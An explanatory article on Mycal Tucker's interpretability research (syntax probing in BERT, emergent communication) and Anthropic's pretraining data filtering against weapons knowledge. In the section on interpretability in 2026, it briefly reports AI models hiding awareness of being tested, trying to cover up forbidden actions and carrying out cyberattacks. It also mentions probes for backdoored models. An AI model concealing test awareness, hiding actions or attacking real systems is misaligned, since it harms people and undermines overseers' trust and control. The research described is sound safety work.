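# Mycal Tucker's research on interpretability and pretraining data filtering

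## Tucker's career and the ideas needed to follow the work

Mycal Tucker is a machine-learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what neural networks have learned and how they use it, and on pretraining data filtering, which means removing selected documents from a language model's training text before training begins. Tucker received a PhD from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024 and has since published research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. For the PhD, Tucker tested whether language models use the grammar they encode and designed networks whose internal signals people can read. At Anthropic, Tucker studied whether a developer can keep knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of a model without damaging its other abilities.

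Developers of a modern AI system choose a network design, a training task and a body of data. Training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the system's abilities. No person chooses these numbers individually, so a developer cannot read the source code to find out why a model gave a certain answer, or whether it could help somebody make a nerve agent. Much of AI safety research tries to address this problem by examining trained networks, building networks that are easier to understand, or controlling the data they are trained on. Tucker has worked on all three approaches.

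Some of this work is more closely connected to safety than the rest. The filtering research directly addresses the danger that people with basic technical training could use a model's knowledge to develop weapons of mass destruction. The earlier papers on grammar don't address such a danger, but one of their main tools, the probe, has since found a use in safety. A probe is a small network that researchers train to read some property out of a larger model's internal numbers. In April 2024, for instance, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that probes can detect when a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour is about to act dangerously.

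### From robotics to language models

Tucker completed a first degree at MIT in June 2015, with a double major in computer science and aerospace engineering, and a Master of Engineering in September 2016, in MIT's Robust Robotics Group with Nicholas Roy as adviser. A robot that follows instructions has to link each phrase to something in its surroundings, which roboticists call grounding. In the master's research, Tucker extended a grounding model so that a mobile robot could learn new phrases and new objects by itself. From August 2016 to August 2018, Tucker was a software engineer at Amazon Robotics, designing and testing algorithms for allocating orders in new types of warehouse.

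In August 2018 Tucker returned to MIT for a doctorate in the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics, joining Julie Shah's Interactive Robotics Group. Tucker's research there increasingly drew on the science of human language. Tucker was a teaching assistant in three departments, including for a course in computational psycholinguistics, which uses computer models to study how people process language. Roger Levy of MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences became a regular co-author. The bibliographic page *Mycal Tucker* lists 19 publications between 2017 and 2024, though a few are preprint and final versions of the same paper. Nearly all were written with co-authors.

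Published papers date Tucker's move to Anthropic only roughly. The slides for *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), a paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, still list an MIT email address for Tucker. The earliest dated sign of the new affiliation is *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a journal article of 2 April 2025. Anthropic is first in its list of affiliations, and the others, two MIT departments and New York University, account for the three other authors. These dates are only loose limits, because people can keep using an old address after changing jobs and journals are slow to publish. The article also doesn't show what Tucker did at Anthropic, because it continues the doctoral research. *Trading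 off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (Tucker, Levy and colleagues, 2022) had already set out the same approach, with the same four authors.

Tucker's work at Anthropic appears in one study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic published it on 19 August 2025 on its *Alignment Science Blog*, which it uses for research notes and early findings that it does not think warrant a full publication. Tucker is the second of eleven named authors, but the study does not list individual contributions, so it is unclear which parts were Tucker's.

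### What Tucker has said alone

The few statements by Tucker alone date from the years at MIT. Tucker wrote on a personal website, "I focus primarily on interpretability of AI systems," and listed three kinds of this work: custom-built networks for tasks such as fair classification (sorting cases without relying on a trait such as sex or race), probes of the linguistic properties of language models, and methods for learning representations that people can understand.

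In a résumé from early in the doctorate, Tucker put these interests as three questions. The first was what language models have learned besides producing realistic text, and whether there is evidence that they use linguistic principles. The second was how networks encode information when they learn to communicate with each other, and "can we make it understandable to humans?" The third was whether a network that outperforms people at a task could learn a pattern and then teach it to them. The first two questions became the two halves of Tucker's doctoral thesis.

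The thesis *Using Principles from Cognitive Science to Analyze and Guide Language-Related Neural Networks* (2024) is the fullest account Tucker has given alone. In it, Tucker asks how far AI systems learn language in a "human-like" way. Tucker concedes that a general definition of "human-like" may be impossible, and so borrows narrower definitions from cognitive science that allow measurement. One concerns vocabulary. Human languages seem to compress meanings into a small number of words with near-optimal efficiency, and Tucker asks how to train artificial agents to do the same. The other concerns sentence structure. People understand sentences as phrases nested within phrases, and Tucker examines whether large language models use similar structures when they predict text, finding that only some of them do.

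Tucker, who submitted the thesis on 28 May 2024, presents its two halves as parts of a single "feedback loop" in AI development, in which researchers train new models and analyse existing ones. In the abstract, Tucker gives the aim as "more human-like AI" and does not mention safety. The two goals only partly overlap. A network that names colours much as people do is probably easier to understand, at least on colours, but the resemblance alone does not show what else the network has learned or what it will do.

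There is no known interview or essay in which Tucker discusses AI risk, so the public record consists of papers, the thesis and short personal pages. The filtering study's warnings about weapons are joint statements by eleven authors. They also reflect Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, which oblige the company to limit the spread of harmful information by its models. It would be a mistake to read the warnings as Tucker's personal forecast.

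### Terms

A neural network computes in stages, or **layers**. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple rule to each sum and passes the new list on. Suppose a layer receives the list (1, 2). One unit computes 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, and another computes 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1. If the rule is to replace negative numbers with zero, the layer passes on (2.5, 0). The multipliers (0.5, 1, 1 and −1) are weights, and training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to improve the final output. Large language models stack dozens of layers, some of which also mix in information from the other words in a text.

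An **embedding** is the list of numbers by which a network represents a word, image or other input at some layer. In a toy network with two numbers per word, "cat" might be (0.9, 0.1), "dog" (0.8, 0.2) and "invoice" (0.1, 0.9). If these are plotted as points, "cat" is about 0.14 from "dog" and 1.13 from "invoice", so words with similar meanings are roughly closer together. Embeddings in real models have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and reading through them usually tells a person nothing. An input's embedding also changes from layer to layer. The word "bank" can start with the same numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan" but have quite different ones a few layers later, after the network has combined it with information from the neighbouring words.

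**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Given the words "The girl saw the", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the word that came next in the text slightly more probable. By repeating this over a very large corpus, the model learns much grammar and factual knowledge, because both help with prediction. The procedure does not distinguish harmful facts from harmless ones, so if the corpus contains instructions for making a toxin, the model learns to predict them just as it learns to predict a recipe for bread.

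**Fine-tuning** is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, training on a few thousand customer questions with good answers can turn a general text predictor into a help-desk assistant. Because fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced, much of the earlier knowledge survives, sometimes unnoticed.

A **classifier** sorts inputs into categories, normally by giving each one a score. Someone then chooses a threshold that separates the categories. For example, a classifier for weapons-related text might score a synthesis route for a nerve agent at 0.98, an article on vaccine production at 0.70, a school chemistry lesson at 0.20 and a football report at 0.01. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would remove only the nerve-agent document, while a threshold of 0.5 would also remove the vaccine article. Lowering the threshold can catch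 more dangerous text but also remove more useful science, so the right threshold depends on the filter's purpose. Probes are often classifiers too, but they take another model's embeddings as input instead of documents.

**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Take a speaker who sees one of four equally likely colours (red, orange, green or blue) and says one word to a listener. Before the word, the listener faces four possibilities, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. If the speaker has a separate word for each colour, the word removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information between colour and word is 2 bits. If the speaker says "warm" for red and orange and "cool" for green and blue, two possibilities remain after either word, so 1 bit of uncertainty is left and the mutual information is 1 bit. For a colour m and a word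 w, the general formula is

I(m; w) = Σ p(m, w) log₂ [ p(m, w) / ( p(m) p(w) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of colour and word. In the warm-and-cool language four pairs occur, each with probability 1/4. The fraction for each pair is (1/4) / (1/4 × 1/2) = 2, whose logarithm is 1, and the average over the pairs is again 1 bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

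Vocabulary size sets only an upper limit on mutual information. A speaker who picks "warm" or "cool" by tossing a coin has two words but conveys 0 bits. Mutual information is therefore a better measure of how complex a language is in use than a word count, and Tucker and colleagues use it to measure roughly how many bits the speaker devotes to communication.

### Data, structure and inspection

People who want to influence or understand a model can choose its training data, design its structure, or examine it after training, though each approach has drawbacks.

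Choosing the pretraining data is the earliest intervention. Chen and colleagues favour filtering dangerous documents out of the corpus because existing methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something can struggle to remove it fully without harming other abilities. But a developer has to decide what to filter before pretraining, the most expensive stage, and changing that decision means pretraining again. Data can also be dual-use, as with general chemistry, which is useful for making both poisons and medicines. Chen and colleagues leave open how precisely a filter can separate harmful material from useful material.

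Design works through the network's architecture and the goals that its training rewards. In their research on communication between artificial agents, Tucker and co-authors penalized the agents for every bit they used, which pushed them towards small vocabularies like those people have. Design can also contain dangerous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a language model that holds such knowledge in separate modules, which an operator can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. Filtering the training data doesn't offer this choice, because every user gets the same model. But the design approach requires training a model to the new specification, so it doesn't help with models already in use.

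Examining a network after training suits those models because it requires access to the network's internal numbers but no new pretraining. The results are hard to interpret because an embedding may contain information that the later layers ignore. A probe that recovers a sentence's structure from an embedding therefore proves only that the structure is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the embedding and check whether the output changes.

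## Testing whether language models use the syntax they encode, 2021 to 2022

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning trained probes that recovered much of a sentence's grammatical structure from the embeddings of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words on either side. The probes showed that its embeddings contain information about syntax, but not whether BERT uses that information to make its predictions. Tucker's papers of 2021 and 2022 addressed this question.

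### Finding a parse tree in an embedding

A parse tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The woman saw the boy", the verb "saw" is the root, at depth 0. "Woman" and "boy" depend on it directly, at depth 1, and each "the" depends on its noun, at depth 2. The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "woman" and "boy" are 2 apart because each is linked to "saw".

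Hewitt and Manning's depth probe predicts the depth of each word, and their distance probe predicts the distance between each pair. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the embeddings of two words, the distance probe computes

predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

where B is a matrix of weights that the probe learns from sentences with known trees. Joining up the words with the shortest predicted distances gives a tree.

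Hewitt and Manning kept the probes this simple because a large probe might learn grammar from its own training data and work out the tree by itself. Its accuracy would then reveal little about BERT. But even a simple probe can find information that the model never uses. In their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use probes only to generate hypotheses, and to test those hypotheses by other means.

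### Changing the parse

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, ran such a test by intervening in the model. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the model after layer k. The first k layers turn a sentence into embeddings, z.
2. Train a probe f on embeddings from that layer. The training data were 5,000 entries from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with parse trees.
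3. Pick a valid parse p for an ambiguous sentence and calculate a loss L(f(z), p), which measures how far the probe's output is from that parse. Then change the embedding in small steps that reduce the loss: z′ ← z′ − η∇L(f(z′), p), where η sets the size of the step.
4. Pass the result, called a counterfactual embedding, through the remaining layers and see whether the model's output changes.

Unlike ordinary training, step 3 keeps the weights fixed and changes the embedding. It stops after 5,000 optimization steps in a row without improvement.

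The sentence "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" has two readings, depending on the missing word. With "was", it joins two clauses, "the woman saw the boy" and "the dog was falling". With "were", the woman saw that the boy and the dog were falling. The two readings have different trees. In a typical dependency tree for the "were" reading, "dog" attaches directly to "boy", at a distance of 1. In the "was" reading, the path runs from "boy" to "saw" to "falling" to "dog", a distance of 3. To impose the "were" reading, the procedure changes the embeddings until the probe's predicted distances match the "were" tree. The loss does not refer to either word, but "were" should still become more probable if the later layers use the same representation of syntax as the probe.

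Yanai Elazar and colleagues had earlier removed the features that a probe relied on and checked whether the model got worse. Removal can show that a model uses a property, while swapping one parse for another also lets researchers predict in which direction the output should move.

Tucker, Qian and Levy tried this on two versions of BERT, one trained to fill in hidden words and one fine-tuned to answer questions by marking a stretch of the text. They built two suites of ambiguous sentences for each version.

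| Suite | Model | Sentences | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Masked-word | 243 | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | "was" or "were" |
| NP/Z | Masked-word | 60 | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | an adverb ("immediately") or a noun or pronoun ("she") |
| RC | Question-answering | 192 | The tall women and poor men who were corrupt paid the politician. Who was corrupt? | both groups, or only the men |
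| NP/VP | Question-answering | 144 | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | the girl or the boy |

Interventions using the distance probes changed the masked-word model's predictions. With a three-layer probe, imposing the plural parse in the Coordination suite significantly raised the probability of plural words at several layers, including 6 to 14. In the NP/Z suite, imposing the adverb parse raised the probability of adverbs at layers 4 to 13. The three-layer probe also worked better than Hewitt and Manning's linear one, which counted against the advice to keep probes simple. If a complex probe had merely done its own parsing, changing its output should not have affected BERT's predictions.

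Depth probes predicted depth well but had no consistent effect on the same model. Tucker, Qian and Levy concluded that the model relies on something like distances in the tree rather than depths.

The question-answering model showed no consistent effect with any probe. Its answers depended more on the layer at which the researchers intervened than on the parse they imposed. The trees that the probe recovered after the interventions had the intended structure, so the embeddings had changed as planned but the model hadn't responded. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the model might not use syntax, though they acknowledged that they could not prove it. This was plausible because earlier research had found that fine-tuning on a specific task makes a model's representations less like human ones.

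### Two copies of the same information

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) proposed a different explanation in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* They argued that a model might encode syntax more than once, and that a probe might learn to use a different copy from the one the model uses.

Suppose that an embedding consists of two numbers, each of which is 1 for the plural reading and −1 for the singular. A plural sentence has the embedding (1, 1). The model's later layers use only the first number, and the probe has learned to use only the second. Gradient descent changes only the second number, because changing the first would not affect the probe's output, and so produces the counterfactual embedding (1, −1). The probe now gives the singular reading, but the model still predicts "were", and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model ignores syntax.

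To check whether BERT's embeddings are redundant in this way, Tucker and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a word's depth in the parse tree and its embedding at layer 4. They did this for the whole embedding of 768 numbers and for each half. They also included a third model, fine-tuned for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

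| Model | First half (nats) | Second half (nats) | Whole (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question-answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| NLI | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Either half of the question-answering model's embedding holds nearly as much information about depth as the whole. The whole held an estimated 2.8 nats, compared with the roughly 5.5 it would hold if the two halves held separate information. These estimates come from a neural network trained to find a lower bound on mutual information, and they cover only one layer and one way of splitting the embedding in half. They are good evidence of redundancy, but they don't show that BERT and the 2021 probes relied on different copies of the information.

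The researchers addressed this with a dropout probe, which has an extra first layer that hides a random part of the embedding in every training batch. In the two-number example, a probe that relied only on the second number would fail whenever that number was hidden, so the probe learns to use both. Gradient descent then changes both numbers, giving (−1, −1), and the model's later layers receive the singular value whichever number they use. The researchers switched dropout off when they made the counterfactual embeddings.

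With dropout, depth probes also changed the masked-word model's predictions, so the 2021 conclusion that the model doesn't rely on depth was probably a false negative. The question-answering model's answers now changed too. In prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", imposing either parse moved the answer towards the people that parse described as tall. At layer 2, the choice of parse shifted the model's predictions by at most 2% with a standard distance probe and by roughly 20% with a dropout rate of 0.5. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for sentences like the one about the telescope.

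Besides adding dropout, the 2022 experiments used the smaller base version of BERT instead of the large one and trained the probes for up to 100 passes through the data, where the 2021 probes had stopped at 30. Even without dropout, the better-trained distance probes had a small effect on the question-answering model. The fairest comparison is therefore between the 2022 probes with and without dropout, and the difference is large.

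Tucker and colleagues then used the method to correct the model's mistakes. They wrote 288 prompts such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", where "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. Changing the embeddings at layer 4 to match the correct parse improved the model's answers without retraining, and probes with dropout typically helped more. On the small validation set used to choose the layer, the best F1 score at layer 4 (the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, out of 100) was 75.8 with dropout and 73.4 without. The gain is modest, and someone must supply the correct parse. But the improvement is some of the best evidence in the paper, because an intervention that only disrupted the model would be unlikely to make its answers more accurate.

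The interventions still had almost no effect on the NLI models. The researchers tested one model trained on a standard dataset and another also trained on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that judge by shared words and ignore structure. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced", though every word of the second sentence appears in the first. On 486 HANS prompts, the first model always answered that the second sentence followed and was right 50% of the time, while the second model was right 99% of the time. But on a separate set of ambiguous sentences, no intervention shifted either model's predictions by more than 1%.

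Tucker and colleagues suggest that the second model may have learned to pass HANS without using syntax. If so, test scores can be a poor guide to what a model has learned. But their paper had already shown that a null result can mislead, and the model might represent the relevant structure in a form that neither depth nor distance probes detect. They also imposed the correct parse on the HANS prompts and saw no significant change in accuracy, but the model already scored 99%, so it had almost no room to improve.

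### Did the interventions create unnatural embeddings?

A dropout probe spreads its changes over more of the embedding, and the effects grew with both the dropout rate and the number of gradient steps. Larger effects are not automatically better evidence, though. They could mean that the probe was reaching more copies of the syntax, or that the procedure was pushing the embedding so far from anything the model normally produces that the model's behaviour was no longer a good guide to how it works on real sentences.

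Tucker, Qian and Levy discussed their method's resemblance to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give a wrong label. They argued that their method moves an embedding between valid readings of the same sentence and doesn't aim for an error. The direction of the effects supports them, because random damage might make "were" more probable but would not be expected to favour "were" under one parse and "was" under the other. The null result for NLI is further support, since those models also came from BERT base and the same kind of intervention barely changed their outputs.

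The 2022 paper also reports that dropout made the probes slightly worse at recovering parse trees, so better parsing can't explain why dropout probes had larger effects. But this result doesn't show how natural the altered embeddings were. When the researchers injected correct parses, the probes with the most dropout did worse once gradient descent had pushed the loss very low. Tucker and colleagues suspected that these embeddings had left the model's normal range, and called for further study. Comparing the changes with random ones of the same size would help separate the two explanations, as would measuring how far each counterfactual embedding lies from natural ones.

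Later researchers have examined both problems. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested several interventions on BERT, including gradient-based ones of the kind Tucker, Qian and Levy introduced. BERT had to choose a verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", and the interventions changed whether it represented the subject as singular or plural. The researchers then used separately trained probes to score each method from 0 to 1 on completeness (whether the subject's number had fully changed) and selectivity (whether the number of the other noun, "keys", had stayed the same).

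In BERT's final layer, the best gradient-based method scored 0.89 for completeness but only 0.40 for selectivity, meaning it changed the target but also changed a lot else. A linear method called AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. But in layers 1 to 9, the gradient-based methods had the best balance of the two. This is fairly encouraging for the 2022 results, because Tucker and colleagues found that earlier layers were typically more responsive. However, Canby and colleagues found no method that was reliable at every layer, and they changed a single yes-or-no property, which is much simpler than a parse tree.

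An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a tiny network with three internal units, which assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. Natural members of class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The researchers added the average difference between the two classes to an input from class B. The network switched its answer to A, but only because the third unit had become active. Someone who saw only the answer would think the intervention had found the network's normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues also found that several common interventions push the embeddings of real models outside their natural range. This is often harmless because later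 layers ignore the difference, but the researchers know of no general method for telling the harmless cases from the misleading ones.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often interventions mislead in practice. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so the researchers knew that any intervention that depended on them was misleading. They looked most closely at distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an embedding to swap between two inputs to produce a chosen answer. On a task about pronouns, 81% to 100% of its successes ran mainly through the planted pathways, except where the researchers had designed the pathways to keep every unit within its normal range.

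Liu and Chen then looked for the same problem in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units working outside their normal range. The exception was a restricted form of the search in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious. The low figure is only partly reassuring, because the check almost never detects a pathway in which each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unnatural.

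That study did not test BERT or Tucker's method. Tucker's method probably has one advantage over distributed alignment search, which trains directly on the model's answers and so can learn to use any route that produces the right one. Tucker's gradient descent uses only the probe's output. Grant and colleagues' tiny network shows that this is not full protection, since adding an average difference doesn't optimize for the answer either. The BERT experiments make it likely that two of the models used syntactic information, with stronger evidence for the masked-word model than for the question-answering one. They give much weaker evidence about how the models used it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, likewise calls the evidence from causal probing preliminary.

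### Interpretability by the end of 2026

The models in these experiments are now outdated. BERT large has about 340 million parameters and fills in missing words, whereas the leading systems of 2026 are far larger, write long chains of reasoning and carry out tasks as agents. Safety researchers now more often want to know whether a model has recognized a test, or why it tried to cover up a forbidden action, and few need to know whether it represents relative clauses.

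The field's goals have also changed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described how Google DeepMind's team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that directly affect safety. Anthropic's team has made a similar shift, and Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers can learn less from reading the text. Another is that Claude and other models have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and Anthropic wants to find out why.

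A newer tool translates embeddings into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an embedding in words and a second to reconstruct the embedding from the description. Unlike a probe, this doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which property to look for. Using the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. As with probes, though, a description can be accurate about what an embedding contains and still mention things that play no part in the model's next action. The researchers checked their findings with other methods for reasons like this.

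The difference between encoding information and using it matters more for some purposes than for others. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a probe that detects only a correlation may sometimes be good enough, provided the correlation holds in the situations where people use the probe. Such a probe could work as an alarm for dangerous behaviour, but it isn't enough for investigating why a model misbehaved, which requires identifying what caused the action.

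## Building networks and artificial languages that people can read, 2021 to 2023

Alongside the work on probes, Tucker tried to build networks that people could read from the start. Most of these experiments involve emergent communication, in which researchers train artificial agents on a shared task and the agents develop their own signals to earn the reward. The researchers don't specify what the signals should mean, so people often can't understand the resulting language.

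### From one-hot messages to prototypes

In a typical game, a speaker sees a target and a listener has to find it. In many earlier experiments, the speaker sent one-hot messages, which are lists of numbers with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. With three numbers, the possible messages are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each can work like a word, but every pair is the same distance apart, √2. If the messages mean "cat", "dog" and "truck", then "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "truck". A person who has learned two of the messages therefore can't use the position of the third to infer anything about its meaning.

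*Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a speaker that learns the form of its messages during training. The speaker still makes a one-hot choice internally, but the network multiplies that choice by a table of trainable numbers, which selects one row to send as the message. Each row is a prototype, a learned point in the space of possible messages, and training can move prototypes with related meanings closer together.

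One-hot messages are an optimal defence against noise when all messages are equally likely, all mistakes are equally bad, and there are as many messages as numbers in each message. Outside those conditions, other messages can do better. The researchers simulated a case with three messages in which confusing two of them carried no penalty. One-hot messages scored an average of 0.91 out of 1, while a set that used the same signal for those two scored 0.96.

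They then trained agents on a game with three landmarks at the corners of a triangle. The speaker knew which landmark was the target and sent nine numbers, each between 0 and 1, to which the researchers added random noise with a spread of about 0.9. The reward was the negative of the listener's distance from the target, so scores closer to zero are better. The median over five training runs was −124 with prototypes and −201 with one-hot messages. Prototypes can help here because three of them can sit at corners of the nine-dimensional space that are √6 (about 2.4) apart, while one-hot messages are always 1.41 apart. The researchers added noise only during training, so the scores measure how well the agents learned to communicate despite it.

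Prototypes did not always beat one-hot messages. In a game with nine fixed landmarks, no noise and nine numbers per message, the two methods scored −65 and −66. When targets could appear anywhere, prototypes scored −113.6 and one-hot messages −111.8, and both did worse than agents that could send any numbers (−97.8). But in this second game, prototypes could be blended in a way that one-hot messages cannot. When the researchers sent a message halfway between two prototypes, the listener often went to a point halfway between their usual destinations.

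### Could people understand the messages?

To test the messages on people, Tucker and colleagues trained agents to communicate about small photographs from ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. They drew the ten learned messages as points on a flat map and showed participants eight of them with labels and one of the other two without. Participants then saw a picture from each of the two remaining classes, always one animal and one vehicle, and chose the one they thought the unlabelled point stood for.

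Participants were right 70% of the time on average, against 66% for a map made from a BERT-based language model's embeddings of the class names. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .073). One of the five trained models had failed to learn the game properly, and participants scored only 49% with it. They scored between 70% and 79% with the other four, and the difference is highly significant when the failed model is excluded. Excluding it is partly defensible, since a developer could have spotted the failure from the training reward before involving any people. But the researchers made that comparison after seeing the results, and they treated 2,093 answers from 253 people as independent. The task was also fairly easy, because participants only had to notice whether a point lay nearer the animals or the vehicles.

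Communication from people to agents was harder. The researchers kept one animal class and one vehicle class out of training, fixed the agents' messages to embeddings of the class names, and gave the agents 100 labelled examples. They then replaced the speaker's messages with embeddings of human-written descriptions. Listeners chose the right picture 70% of the time for familiar classes but only 56% for new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Agents trained to send unrestricted numbers scored 53%. The prototypes made it barely possible for agents to use new descriptions, which one-hot agents cannot do at all.

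### Prototypes for categories

Prototypes can also stand for categories inside a classifier. In *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, Tucker and Shah (2022) gave one network several sets of prototypes, such as a set for credit risk and a set for age group. The line through the two credit-risk prototypes is a "concept subspace", and the network classifies applicants by their position along it. Larger sets of prototypes define planes or higher-dimensional spaces.

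The angle between two subspaces controls how the labels relate. For two lines, Tucker and Shah's alignment measure is the squared cosine of the angle, which is 0 at right angles, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 1 for parallel lines. For larger subspaces, it averages over pairs of directions. When the age and credit subspaces are at right angles, moving an applicant along the age line doesn't change the credit prediction. Parallel subspaces suit nested labels, because a step from "dog" towards "bird" is also a step from "pug" towards "toucan". During training, the developer rewards or penalizes alignment to get the relationship they want.

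On a German credit dataset, the network's disparate impact was 0.70, compared with 0.33 to 0.63 for four other methods. This measure compares how often two groups get the favourable prediction, with 1 meaning equally often. The network's accuracy was 0.73, hardly above the 0.70 of a trivial baseline, and one of the other methods did better on another fairness measure. On a second dataset, which covered income, the network had no clear advantage. The evidence of control over the concepts themselves was more convincing. Using a test inspired by the 2021 interventions on BERT, Tucker and Shah moved applicants' embeddings towards the other age group and found no effect on the credit prediction.

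Fairness can reduce accuracy, though. In a task of predicting which of eight holes a worker was reaching for, hiding the worker's identity cut accuracy from 81% to 41%. Adding a nested left-or-right label raised it to 55%.

### Rewarding a simple language

The 2021 agents had no reason to keep their language simple, and a language can be too detailed for people to learn. For their 2022 NeurIPS paper, Tucker and colleagues took a solution from research on human language. Noga Zaslavsky, one of the four authors, had earlier shown with others that the colour vocabularies of many languages come close to an optimal balance described by the information bottleneck. This is the principle of keeping a signal as short as possible while preserving the information that matters. The new paper combined it with the usual reward for doing a task. Training maximizes

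L = λ_U E[U(x, y)] − λ_I E[D(mₓ ‖ m̂_c)] − λ_C I(x; c),

where x is what the speaker sees, c is the message, y is the listener's action and E is an average over many rounds.

- **Utility**, U(x, y), is the reward for the task, such as reaching the right landmark.
- **Lost information**, D(mₓ ‖ m̂_c), measures how far the listener's reconstruction m̂_c is from the speaker's own belief mₓ about what it saw. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two beliefs match and grows as they differ. A language that loses little is called informative.
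- **Complexity**, I(x; c), is the mutual information between what the speaker sees and what it sends, or roughly the number of bits it spends.

The three weights λ set the importance of each term. Utility and informativeness are related, but a word can be useful without being very informative. If the listener only has to tell red from blue, "warm" is enough to identify a red target, but it leaves the listener unsure whether the speaker saw red, orange or yellow.

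With only λ_U above zero, the agents develop a code that suits the training task but may be useless for anything else. With only λ_I, they describe everything in as much detail as they can, which takes a huge vocabulary. With only λ_C, the simplest solution is to say nothing or send the same message every time. The researchers expected human-like languages to appear between these extremes.

### How VQ-VIB chooses a word

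It is hard to train a neural network to maximize this formula directly, because mutual information is hard to calculate and a choice between separate words has no gradient to train on. The paper's method, the Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck (VQ-VIB), avoids both problems.

Suppose the speaker has a codebook of three prototypes, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and sees a reddish colour. Its network turns the colour into the centre and width of a Gaussian, a bell-shaped probability distribution, centred at, say, (0.8, 0.3). The speaker then draws a random point from this distribution, perhaps (0.7, 0.4). That point is 0.5 from (1, 0), 0.81 from (0, 0) and 0.92 from (0, 1), so the speaker sends the nearest prototype, (1, 0). From this message, one network tries to reconstruct the original colour, and another chooses the listener's action.

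The random draw makes it possible to penalize complexity. VQ-VIB penalizes each cloud for differing from a standard one centred at zero with a width of 1, and the average penalty is an upper limit on the mutual information. In one dimension, a cloud of width 1 centred at 2 has a penalty of 2²/2 = 2 nats, while one centred at zero has none. If every colour produced the standard cloud, the penalty would be zero, but the messages would reveal nothing about the colour. A heavier penalty therefore pushes the clouds together, and similar colours end up sharing a word.

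Replacing a sampled point with its nearest prototype still provides no usable gradient, so training uses the standard straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back as if the replacement had not happened. Extra loss terms pull the prototypes and the sampled points towards each other.

### Navigation and colour names

Tucker and colleagues first tested the method on navigation games like those of 2021. The speaker saw the target's position and could send one message at the start, and then the listener had to find the target. As the researchers gradually raised the complexity weight during training, the agents used fewer of the available messages, and each message covered a larger region. The prototypes for neighbouring regions were close together.

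At any given complexity, VQ-VIB agents earned more reward than one-hot agents or an adapted version of the 2021 prototype agents. Enlarging the codebook from 9 to 100 prototypes brought them close to agents that could send unrestricted numbers. Tucker, Levy and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* that the larger codebook helped even when agents used less information than nine words could carry. Starting with many words and merging them seems better than starting with few. A higher weight on informativeness also made agents of every type learn faster.

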